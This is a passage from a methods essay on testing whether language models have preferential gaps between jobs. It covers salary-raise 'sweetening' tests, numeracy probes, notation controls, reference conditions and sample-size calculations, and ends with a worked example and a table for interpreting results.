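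Researchers who study human choices use similar checks. Some add a dominated option, which is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Others give a quiz about the instructions or a numeracy scale, a short set of tasks such as converting 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) recruited 420 people for each of two experiments and asked anyone who failed an instructions quiz, or two attention checks, to withdraw.

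These checks have limits. A dominated option is usually easy to spot, so choosing correctly doesn't show that a person can weigh close alternatives. A numeracy scale measures skill with numbers in general, not whether someone used the salary in a particular choice. Excluding people who fail leaves a sample that is better with numbers than the population it came from. People who make fewer errors also don't always have more consistent preferences. In research on gambles, people who made more errors on checks within one method of measuring preferences have sometimes contradicted themselves less between methods.

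Announcing a check can also affect people's choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and other respects. The instructions told the human participants that they might have to recall details and would earn an extra $0.25 for each correct answer. This encourages careful reading, but it may also lead participants to give the figures more weight when they choose.

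A single pass on the numeracy test is also weaker evidence about a model's later choices than about a person's, because a model in a new conversation no longer has the earlier instructions, which a person would remember. The experimenter therefore needs to estimate how often the model passes.

### Ability and use

A model can answer every factual question about the salaries correctly and still ignore them when it chooses a job. Passing the number comparison, the option-text question or the reference question shows only that the model can use the numbers.

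Li and colleagues found that this gap between ability and use is common. For their six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because the scoring was strict. In the three simulated environments, 5% to 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the expected ones.

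Conversely, they found that when one of these six systems got at least one fact wrong, it still chose the right action 62% to 70% of the time. So a model that fails a numeracy probe may still respond correctly to a raise, perhaps because the error was in a detail the choice didn't depend on.

Other studies report similar gaps, although each has a complication. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 9B picked the identity that matched a cultural clue in 89% of direct questions, but in only 26% of decisions where the clue should have guided its choice. The model could apparently also avoid choosing any identity, so part of the drop may come from avoiding choices based on the association rather than from being unable to use it.

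*PaperGuide* (2026) describes a task in which a model calculated a score for each of three options and then chose one. When Qwen2.5 7B correctly worked out which option was best, it chose that option only 41.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But it worked out the best option in only 13.7% of steps, so some of the correct calculations may have been lucky guesses.

Hidden states and answers can diverge on medical questions too. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a classifier on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B as it read descriptions of medical cases. Given one hazardous case and one harmless case, the classifier would rate the hazardous one as more dangerous 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The study reports this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A model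 could rank the cases almost perfectly and still miss many hazards because it flags a hazard only when it is very sure.

A gap between knowledge and action can also come from the difficulty of the cases. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), models managed a store's inventory while hidden problems threatened to empty the shelves. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had diagnosed the problem correctly than in weeks when it hadn't, probably because severe problems were easier to notice and harder to fix. An experimenter who runs the probes on one set of salaries and the preference test on another could mistake a difference in difficulty between the sets for a failure to use the numbers.

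Li and colleagues propose a test of whether factual questions can explain a wrong action. The researcher groups all the situations in which the factual questions have the same right answers. If at least one action is correct in every situation in the group, a system that knows the facts has enough information to act correctly. If no action is, the facts don't determine what to do, so a system that answers correctly and then acts wrongly hasn't necessarily failed to use them.

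In a sweetening test, this favors the dominance check and the control pair. If more pay is better and the jobs are otherwise the same, a model only needs to know which salary is higher to choose correctly. A model that answers the option-text question correctly and then takes the lower salary has failed to use what it read, or doesn't value pay. If the choice is between accounting and clowning, a model that knows $50,250 is more than $50,000 and still has no preference may be ignoring the salary, or it may have a preferential gap.

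The dominance check and the control pair are therefore the best answers to the objection, because the model has to act on the number. But a model that uses the number correctly when comparing two accounting jobs may not do so when one of them is paired with a clowning job. Li and colleagues found a similar failure in constructed situations where four facts and a short list of rules determined the right action. JEV answered nearly every factual question correctly, and it always chose the right action when it saw only the facts and the rules. When it had to find the facts in a longer history of events, it chose correctly only 79% of the time. Adding a summary of the relevant facts raised this to 97%, while a summary of irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%.

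An experimenter could add a similar summary to the preference prompt, such as "Accounting pays $5,250 more than clowning." This might help a model that had overlooked the salaries, but it might also make pay seem more important, in which case the experimenter would be measuring a different preference.

A raise that decides the dominance check can also be hard to detect in choices between different jobs, because those choices vary more. Suppose a $250 raise adds 0.2 to the value a model gives the accounting job. If the difference in value between two accounting jobs varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model would take the higher salary about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 when the model compares accounting with clowning, the same raise would lift accounting's share of choices from 50% to about 54%, and the experimenter would need about 1,200 trials to have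 an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can directly test whether the model uses the salary when choosing between accounting and clowning. The experimenter first finds a raise large enough to change the model's choices, perhaps to $100,000, then removes the part of the hidden state that the regression used to predict the salary and checks whether the effect of the raise disappears. As a control, the experimenter removes a random part of the same size.

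Armstrong used this method to study the influence of earlier answers. In the 19 instruction-trained models, removing the relevant part left at most 15% of the effect, while removing a random part left at least 75%. A similar result for salaries would mean that the model uses its representation of the salary to choose between the two jobs. The representation might still be too coarse for a $250 raise to affect its choice.

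## Varying the sweetener and reading the results together

A numeracy probe tests a model's handling of numbers with a separate question. An experimenter can also keep the question the same and change the sweetener, for example by writing the salary in words. "$50,250" and "fifty thousand two hundred fifty dollars" are the same salary, so a raise that falls inside a preferential gap should not affect the model's choice in either form. If the model misreads the digits, the raise may affect its choice when written in words but not when written in figures.

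A shift that appears in only one version suggests a number error. A raise that has no effect in any version is weaker evidence, because the raise may fall inside a gap or the model may misread every version.

Each version needs its own baseline, because rewording a prompt can move the point at which a model chooses each option equally often. When Cedro and colleagues rewrote their offer in the first person, the payment that GPT-4o accepted half the time for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49. An experimenter who writes the raised salary in words should also write the original salary and the clown's salary in words, and compare the shifts from baseline instead of the final shares. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 between the two shifts requires 530 trials in each of the four conditions.

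Researchers have tried most of the changes below on arithmetic, comparisons or consumer choices. As controls in a numerical sweetening test, they are proposals.

### Changing how the number is written

The easiest change is to give all amounts the same number of decimal places. Suppose accounting's pay rises by 0.5%, from $9.85 to $9.9 an hour. If the model goes by the last token, as in Ni's explanation of the 9.11 error, the raise looks like a drop from 85 to 9. Writing $9.90 removes the problem. If the model is making this kind of error, accounting's share should rise with $9.90 but stay flat or fall with $9.9, whereas a gap should leave the share unchanged with either.

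Chetverina proposes a tokenizer that applies the same remedy, adding zeros after the decimal point so that 0.1 and 0.100 become the same token sequence. This loses information when the zeros indicate how precise a measurement is, but prices normally have two decimal places anyway.

Writing the amount in words removes the digits, but the model may still misread it. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared digits and words in text embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most were slightly more accurate with words, but accuracy was low with both. Sweetening can also lengthen an option written in words. For example, "fifty thousand dollars" gains three words when the salary rises by $250. A raise from $50,130 to $50,380 avoids this, because both salaries take five number words.

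Matching the number of tokens removes another difference between the options. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 336 arithmetic problems in several number formats. Each extra token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 40%, but the format's familiarity mattered even more. Swapping the comma and the period, as in 922.436,38, leaves the token count unchanged in GPT-4o, yet across models it lowered the odds by about 90%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that models mostly see digit groups separated by periods in places such as IP addresses. So two salaries with equal token counts may still differ in how easily a model reads them.

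A better test compares two raises that have the same value, format and token count but change different tokens. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes, going from $50,000 to $50,250 changes only the last token, while going from $50,800 to $51,050 changes both number tokens. If the gap is wider than $250, neither raise should shift the share. If only one does, the tokens are a likely reason.

Spacing out the digits, as in "5 0 2 5 0", would also equalize the tokens, but models may not understand it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to write a count as four separate digits. From ten items onward, three of the models put the whole number in the last place, as in "0 0 0 11". Although the models were writing numbers rather than reading them, the mistake is a reason to prefer ordinary notation.

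Reddy and colleagues found that two worked examples helped models with unfamiliar formats far more than explaining the format did. Such examples are useful in a numeracy probe but risky in a preference test. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose hotel rooms for a user and estimated how much the models valued each feature. When the prompt included three earlier choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the estimated value of hotel club access rose to between 6 and 10 times its original level.

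Changing the unit can be harmless if the change applies to every amount. When Reusens and colleagues restated their Hong Kong dollar prices in US dollars, most of the estimated values stayed similar, although GPT-4o's value for club access became more extreme.

Mixing units is much riskier. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell sharply as the two quantities got closer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on pairs of metric lengths that differed by at most about 58%, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly the model favored one answer. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76%. If accounting's pay is given per month and clowning's per year, a model may therefore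 compare 4,000 with 45,000.

When changing the unit of both salaries, the experimenter should pick amounts that convert cleanly. For example, a raise from $48,000 to $48,240 a year is a raise from $4,000 to $4,020 a month. But even a model that reads both versions correctly may give $20 a month less weight than $240 a year. If the model's choices change with the unit, that is therefore weaker evidence of a number error than if they change when $9.9 is rewritten as $9.90.

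### Changing the improvement itself

An improvement such as free parking gives the model no number to misread. If adding parking changes how often the model chooses the accounting job and adding $250 to the salary doesn't, the cause may be a number error, but the model may also value parking more than $250. To check, the experimenter can offer two accounting jobs, one with parking and one with an extra $250. If the model chooses each about equally often, it probably values the two improvements about the same, provided that it reads the salaries correctly when they are side by side.

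If neither improvement changes the choice share, a misread number can't be the only explanation. Ajayi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's average choice share stayed nearly flat across their seven verbal steps, although the model could identify which steps were better. If the same model didn't respond to a small raise, we wouldn't need to assume it had misread the salary. But the flat average isn't evidence of a gap, because few of the individual shares were near one half.

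Describing an improvement in words usually makes the option's description longer, and extra description can raise an option's appeal. When Reusens and colleagues removed the text explaining what club access included, the estimated value of club access fell by about half in all three models. A longer description of the harbor view nearly doubled the view's estimated value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this may be a reasonable response to information, since the club text mentioned breakfast and the view text mentioned sunsets. Changing "paid parking" to "free parking" can avoid most of the problem because it only replaces one word.

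A souring provides new evidence only if it uses a new number. The model starts each trial afresh, so a raise from $50,000 to $50,250 and a cut from $50,250 to $50,000 involve the same two prompts. Cutting the clown's pay from $45,000 to $44,750 is more useful. An indifferent model that reads every salary correctly should then choose accounting more often, by about as much as after the $250 raise. If the cut shifts the model's choices and the raise doesn't, the model may have trouble with the figure $50,250. If the model has a preferential gap wide enough to cover both changes, neither should shift its choices.

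The experimenter should also check that the model treats the pay cut as making the job worse, by offering it two clown jobs that differ only in pay. *PriceBench* found that, with other features held equal, several models slightly preferred hotels in the second or third cheapest tenth of prices to those in the cheapest tenth. It suggests that the models treated very low prices as suspicious, in which case a price cut can make an option less attractive to them.

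Testing sweeteners of several sizes can distinguish a model with a gap from an indifferent model with noisy choices. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each extra $250 adds 0.2 to the value of the accounting job, and that the difference in value between the two jobs varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the share of choices that go to accounting after each raise on a $50,000 salary for this model, the same model if it misses every raise below 5%, and a model with a gap that closes at 20%.

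| Raise | New salary | Indifferent, noisy choices | Same, but misses raises below 5% | Gap that closes at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,250 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | $50,500 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | $51,000 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | $52,500 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10% | $55,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 20% | $60,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Above 0.50 |
| 100% | $100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Above 0.50 |

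Noise makes the effect of the smallest raise hard to detect, but larger raises have larger effects. With a 5% raise, about 30 trials per condition would be enough to detect the effect.

The last two columns have the same shape, so the series alone can't distinguish missed raises from a gap. To tell them apart, the experimenter can run the same series on the control pair, which offers two descriptions of the same accounting job. If the model misses small raises there too, its share will stay at one half until the raise reaches 5%. A model with a gap between accounting and clowning should respond to the smallest raise in the control pair but not to a 10% raise in the main test. This comparison could still mislead if the model reads a salary less accurately when the other job is clowning.

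The 100% raise adds a digit to the salary, which might have an effect of its own. An extra step at $99,000 would show whether the share jumps at $100,000.

### Reasoning and calculators

With reasoning on, a model can write out that accounting pays $5,250 more than clowning before it chooses, and a calculator can ensure that the subtraction is right. These aids can reduce number errors, but they don't determine how much the $5,250 should count in the choice.

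Reasoning can also change the preference being measured, as it changed the payments that models accepted in the study by Cedro and colleagues. Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning generally made choices between portfolios more deterministic and had mixed effects on risk aversion. When choices are more deterministic, the same difference in value moves the share of choices further, so reasoning could make a sweetener's effect detectable even if the model already read the sweetener correctly without reasoning.

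Reasoning might also remove the balanced choice that the test needs. A model that reasons about the two jobs might adopt a rule such as "take the higher salary", like the models in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* that picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item. The model would then always choose accounting, at both $50,000 and $50,250.

Reasoning settings also differ between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five models with and without reasoning, notes that the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning. The number of reasoning tokens varied widely between companies, so an experimenter can't treat turning reasoning on as the same change for every model.

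The experimenter should run the numeracy probes and the preference test both with and without reasoning. If the model reads the salaries well without reasoning, but the raise affects its choice only with reasoning, better reading probably isn't the cause of the difference. If reasoning also improves its reading, the experimenter can't tell whether better reading caused the difference.

As a compromise, the prompts in both rounds could include a summary of the pay difference, as suggested earlier, so that they draw equal attention to pay.

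### Two reference conditions

A flat share is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows how the same model behaves when the right answer is clear. Two reference conditions could show this, one in which the raise should decide the choice and one in which it should not.

In the proposed exchange-rate condition, the model chooses for a client who cares only about pay and type of work. The prompt specifies that working as a clown is worth exactly as much to this client as an extra $5,000 a year. Accounting at $50,000 and clowning at $45,000 are then equally good, and accounting at $50,250 is better by $250. A model that reads the numbers and applies the rate should choose accounting about half the time at $50,000 and every time at $50,250. If the share of accounting choices doesn't change, the test can't detect a $250 sweetener in that model, so a flat share in the main test is not evidence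 of a gap.

The prompt should not say that "$50,000 as an accountant equals $45,000 as a clown", because this would put the old salary next to the new one and make the raise easier to notice than in the main test. The $5,000 rate avoids that but requires the model to add, so an arithmetic mistake could hide the raise. The extra figure may also distract the model. Ni cites research in which irrelevant numbers in mathematics problems lowered some models' performance by up to 65%.

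In the gap condition, the model should have no preference even though it reads the raise correctly. In one version, also proposed here, the prompt states that the client has no preference between the jobs whenever accounting pays between $3,000 and $7,000 more, and that the model should pick one at random in that case. It also states that the client always prefers higher pay for the same job. The model should still choose accounting about half the time after the $250 raise, and it should still pass the dominance check.

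The instruction may not work, since the models in *Preference Reasoning* often applied their own rules to comparisons that had no answer. If the share changes, the model may have ignored the instruction, or some feature of the new number, such as its digits or length, may have affected the choice. In the second case, a shift in the main test wouldn't prove indifference either.

In the other version, the experimenter trains the gap into the model. Cullen and colleagues have done this for short and long runs, as described earlier, and their training took five to nine hours on one graphics card. The experimenter could reward an open model for varying its choice of job while always taking the higher salary within a job, then test it on salaries it hadn't seen. This use of the method is also a proposal.

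Their trained model also gives a reason not to rely on a model's explanations. In one sample answer, it left the more valuable coin and explained that "pressing the button will not provide any immediate advantage", although according to the prompt the button gave access to that coin. Someone who read only the explanation might conclude that the model had misunderstood the task, but it was behaving as trained.

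A gap produced by training may differ from one produced by switching between several rankings, the pattern Chawla and colleagues found. Different wordings might favor different rankings, so the experimenter should report the share for each wording as well as the average.

### A worked test

Suppose an experimenter runs 530 trials per condition, half in each order. In the main test, the model chooses accounting 265 times at $50,000 and 276 times at $50,250. The share rises from 0.50 to 0.52, a shift of 0.02. Its standard error is

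√(0.25/530 + 0.25/530) ≈ 0.031,

so the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08. The shift isn't statistically significant, but the upper limit is more informative, because it shows how large an effect the test could have missed.

In the exchange-rate condition, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Assume that an indifferent model would respond as strongly in the main test if it read the salaries correctly, so that the expected shift is 0.30. If number errors alone reduced this to 0.08 or less, the attenuation factor could be at most

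0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 0.27.

Under the simple error model, the factor is twice the probe accuracy minus one, so the accuracy could be at most (1 + 0.27)/2, or about 0.63.

Suppose the model gets 196 of 200 numeracy questions right, an accuracy of 0.98. The attenuation factor is then 0.96, and the main test should have produced a shift of about 0.29. Even the lower 95% limit of the accuracy, about 0.95, is far above the maximum of 0.63. The estimate of 0.30 is also uncertain, but using its lower limit of about 0.25 would raise that maximum only to 0.66, so under the error model, number errors alone can't explain the result.

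Misreadings in the exchange-rate condition would strengthen this conclusion. The shift without errors would then be larger than 0.30, so errors in the main test would have to be even more frequent to reduce it to 0.08.

The result still doesn't establish a gap. The noisy but indifferent model in the table of raises would shift by only 0.04 after a $250 raise, which is inside the interval. Its comparisons could vary less in the exchange-rate condition, where the prompt fixes how much each job is worth, so the assumed shift of 0.30 may be too large for the main test. A 5% raise, to $52,500, would help settle this because it should bring the noisy model's share to 0.84. If the tested model's share stays near one half after that raise, while the control pair responds to the original $250, a gap becomes the best explanation.

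Suppose instead that the model gets only 120 of the 200 numeracy questions right. Its accuracy is 0.60, so the attenuation factor is 0.20 and the predicted shift is 0.06. The 95% interval for the accuracy is about 0.53 to 0.67, which allows predicted shifts from 0.02 to 0.10. Either an indifferent model that often misreads salaries or a model with a gap could easily have produced the observed 0.02, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

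The low accuracy also conflicts with the exchange-rate result. A model with an attenuation factor of 0.20 could move an even split by at most 0.10, yet this model moved it by 0.30. It must have registered the raise more often in the exchange-rate condition than on the numeracy questions. The questions may have been harder to read than the choices, or the exchange-rate prompt may have made the raise unusually clear. The experimenter can't tell which of the two accuracies applies to the main test.

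Solving this with more trials would take about 1,100 per condition to detect a shift of 0.06 with 80% probability, and about 9,800 to detect one of 0.02. It would be better to find a notation in which the model answers the numeracy questions correctly and then repeat the whole test in that notation.

### Conclusions from combined results

The table applies to experiments that balance the order of the options and measure a separate baseline for each version. "Flat" means the share stays near one half and the upper limit of the shift is small.

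| Main test | Other results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Share rises | It also rises in other notations, and stays flat in the gap condition | No gap as wide as this raise; other sweeteners could still fail |
| Share rises | It rises in only one notation, or only when the number gains a digit | The way the number is written affects the choice; cannot tell whether there is a gap |
| Share falls | The model passes or fails the dominance check | Perhaps a backward reading, a liking for round numbers or suspicion of the offer; cannot tell |
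| Flat | The model fails the dominance check | The raise is not a sweetening for this model, so the test says nothing about a gap |
| Flat | The model gives the same letter in both orders | The even share comes from position; cannot tell |
| Flat | The exchange-rate condition is also flat | The test can't detect this sweetener; cannot tell |
| Flat | Large exchange-rate shift, probe accuracy 0.60 | Number error or gap; cannot tell |
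| Flat | Large exchange-rate shift, probe accuracy 0.98 | Number error alone is ruled out under the error model; a gap and noisy indifference remain |
| Flat without reasoning, rises with it | Probe accuracy is high in both settings | Reasoning probably changed the preference or made choices less noisy |
| Flat without reasoning, rises with it | Probe accuracy is high only with reasoning | Better reading or a changed preference; cannot tell |
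| Flat up to a 10% raise | The control pair responds to 0.5%, the exchange-rate shift is large, and a verbal improvement also has no effect | Strong evidence of a gap at least as wide as the 10% raise |
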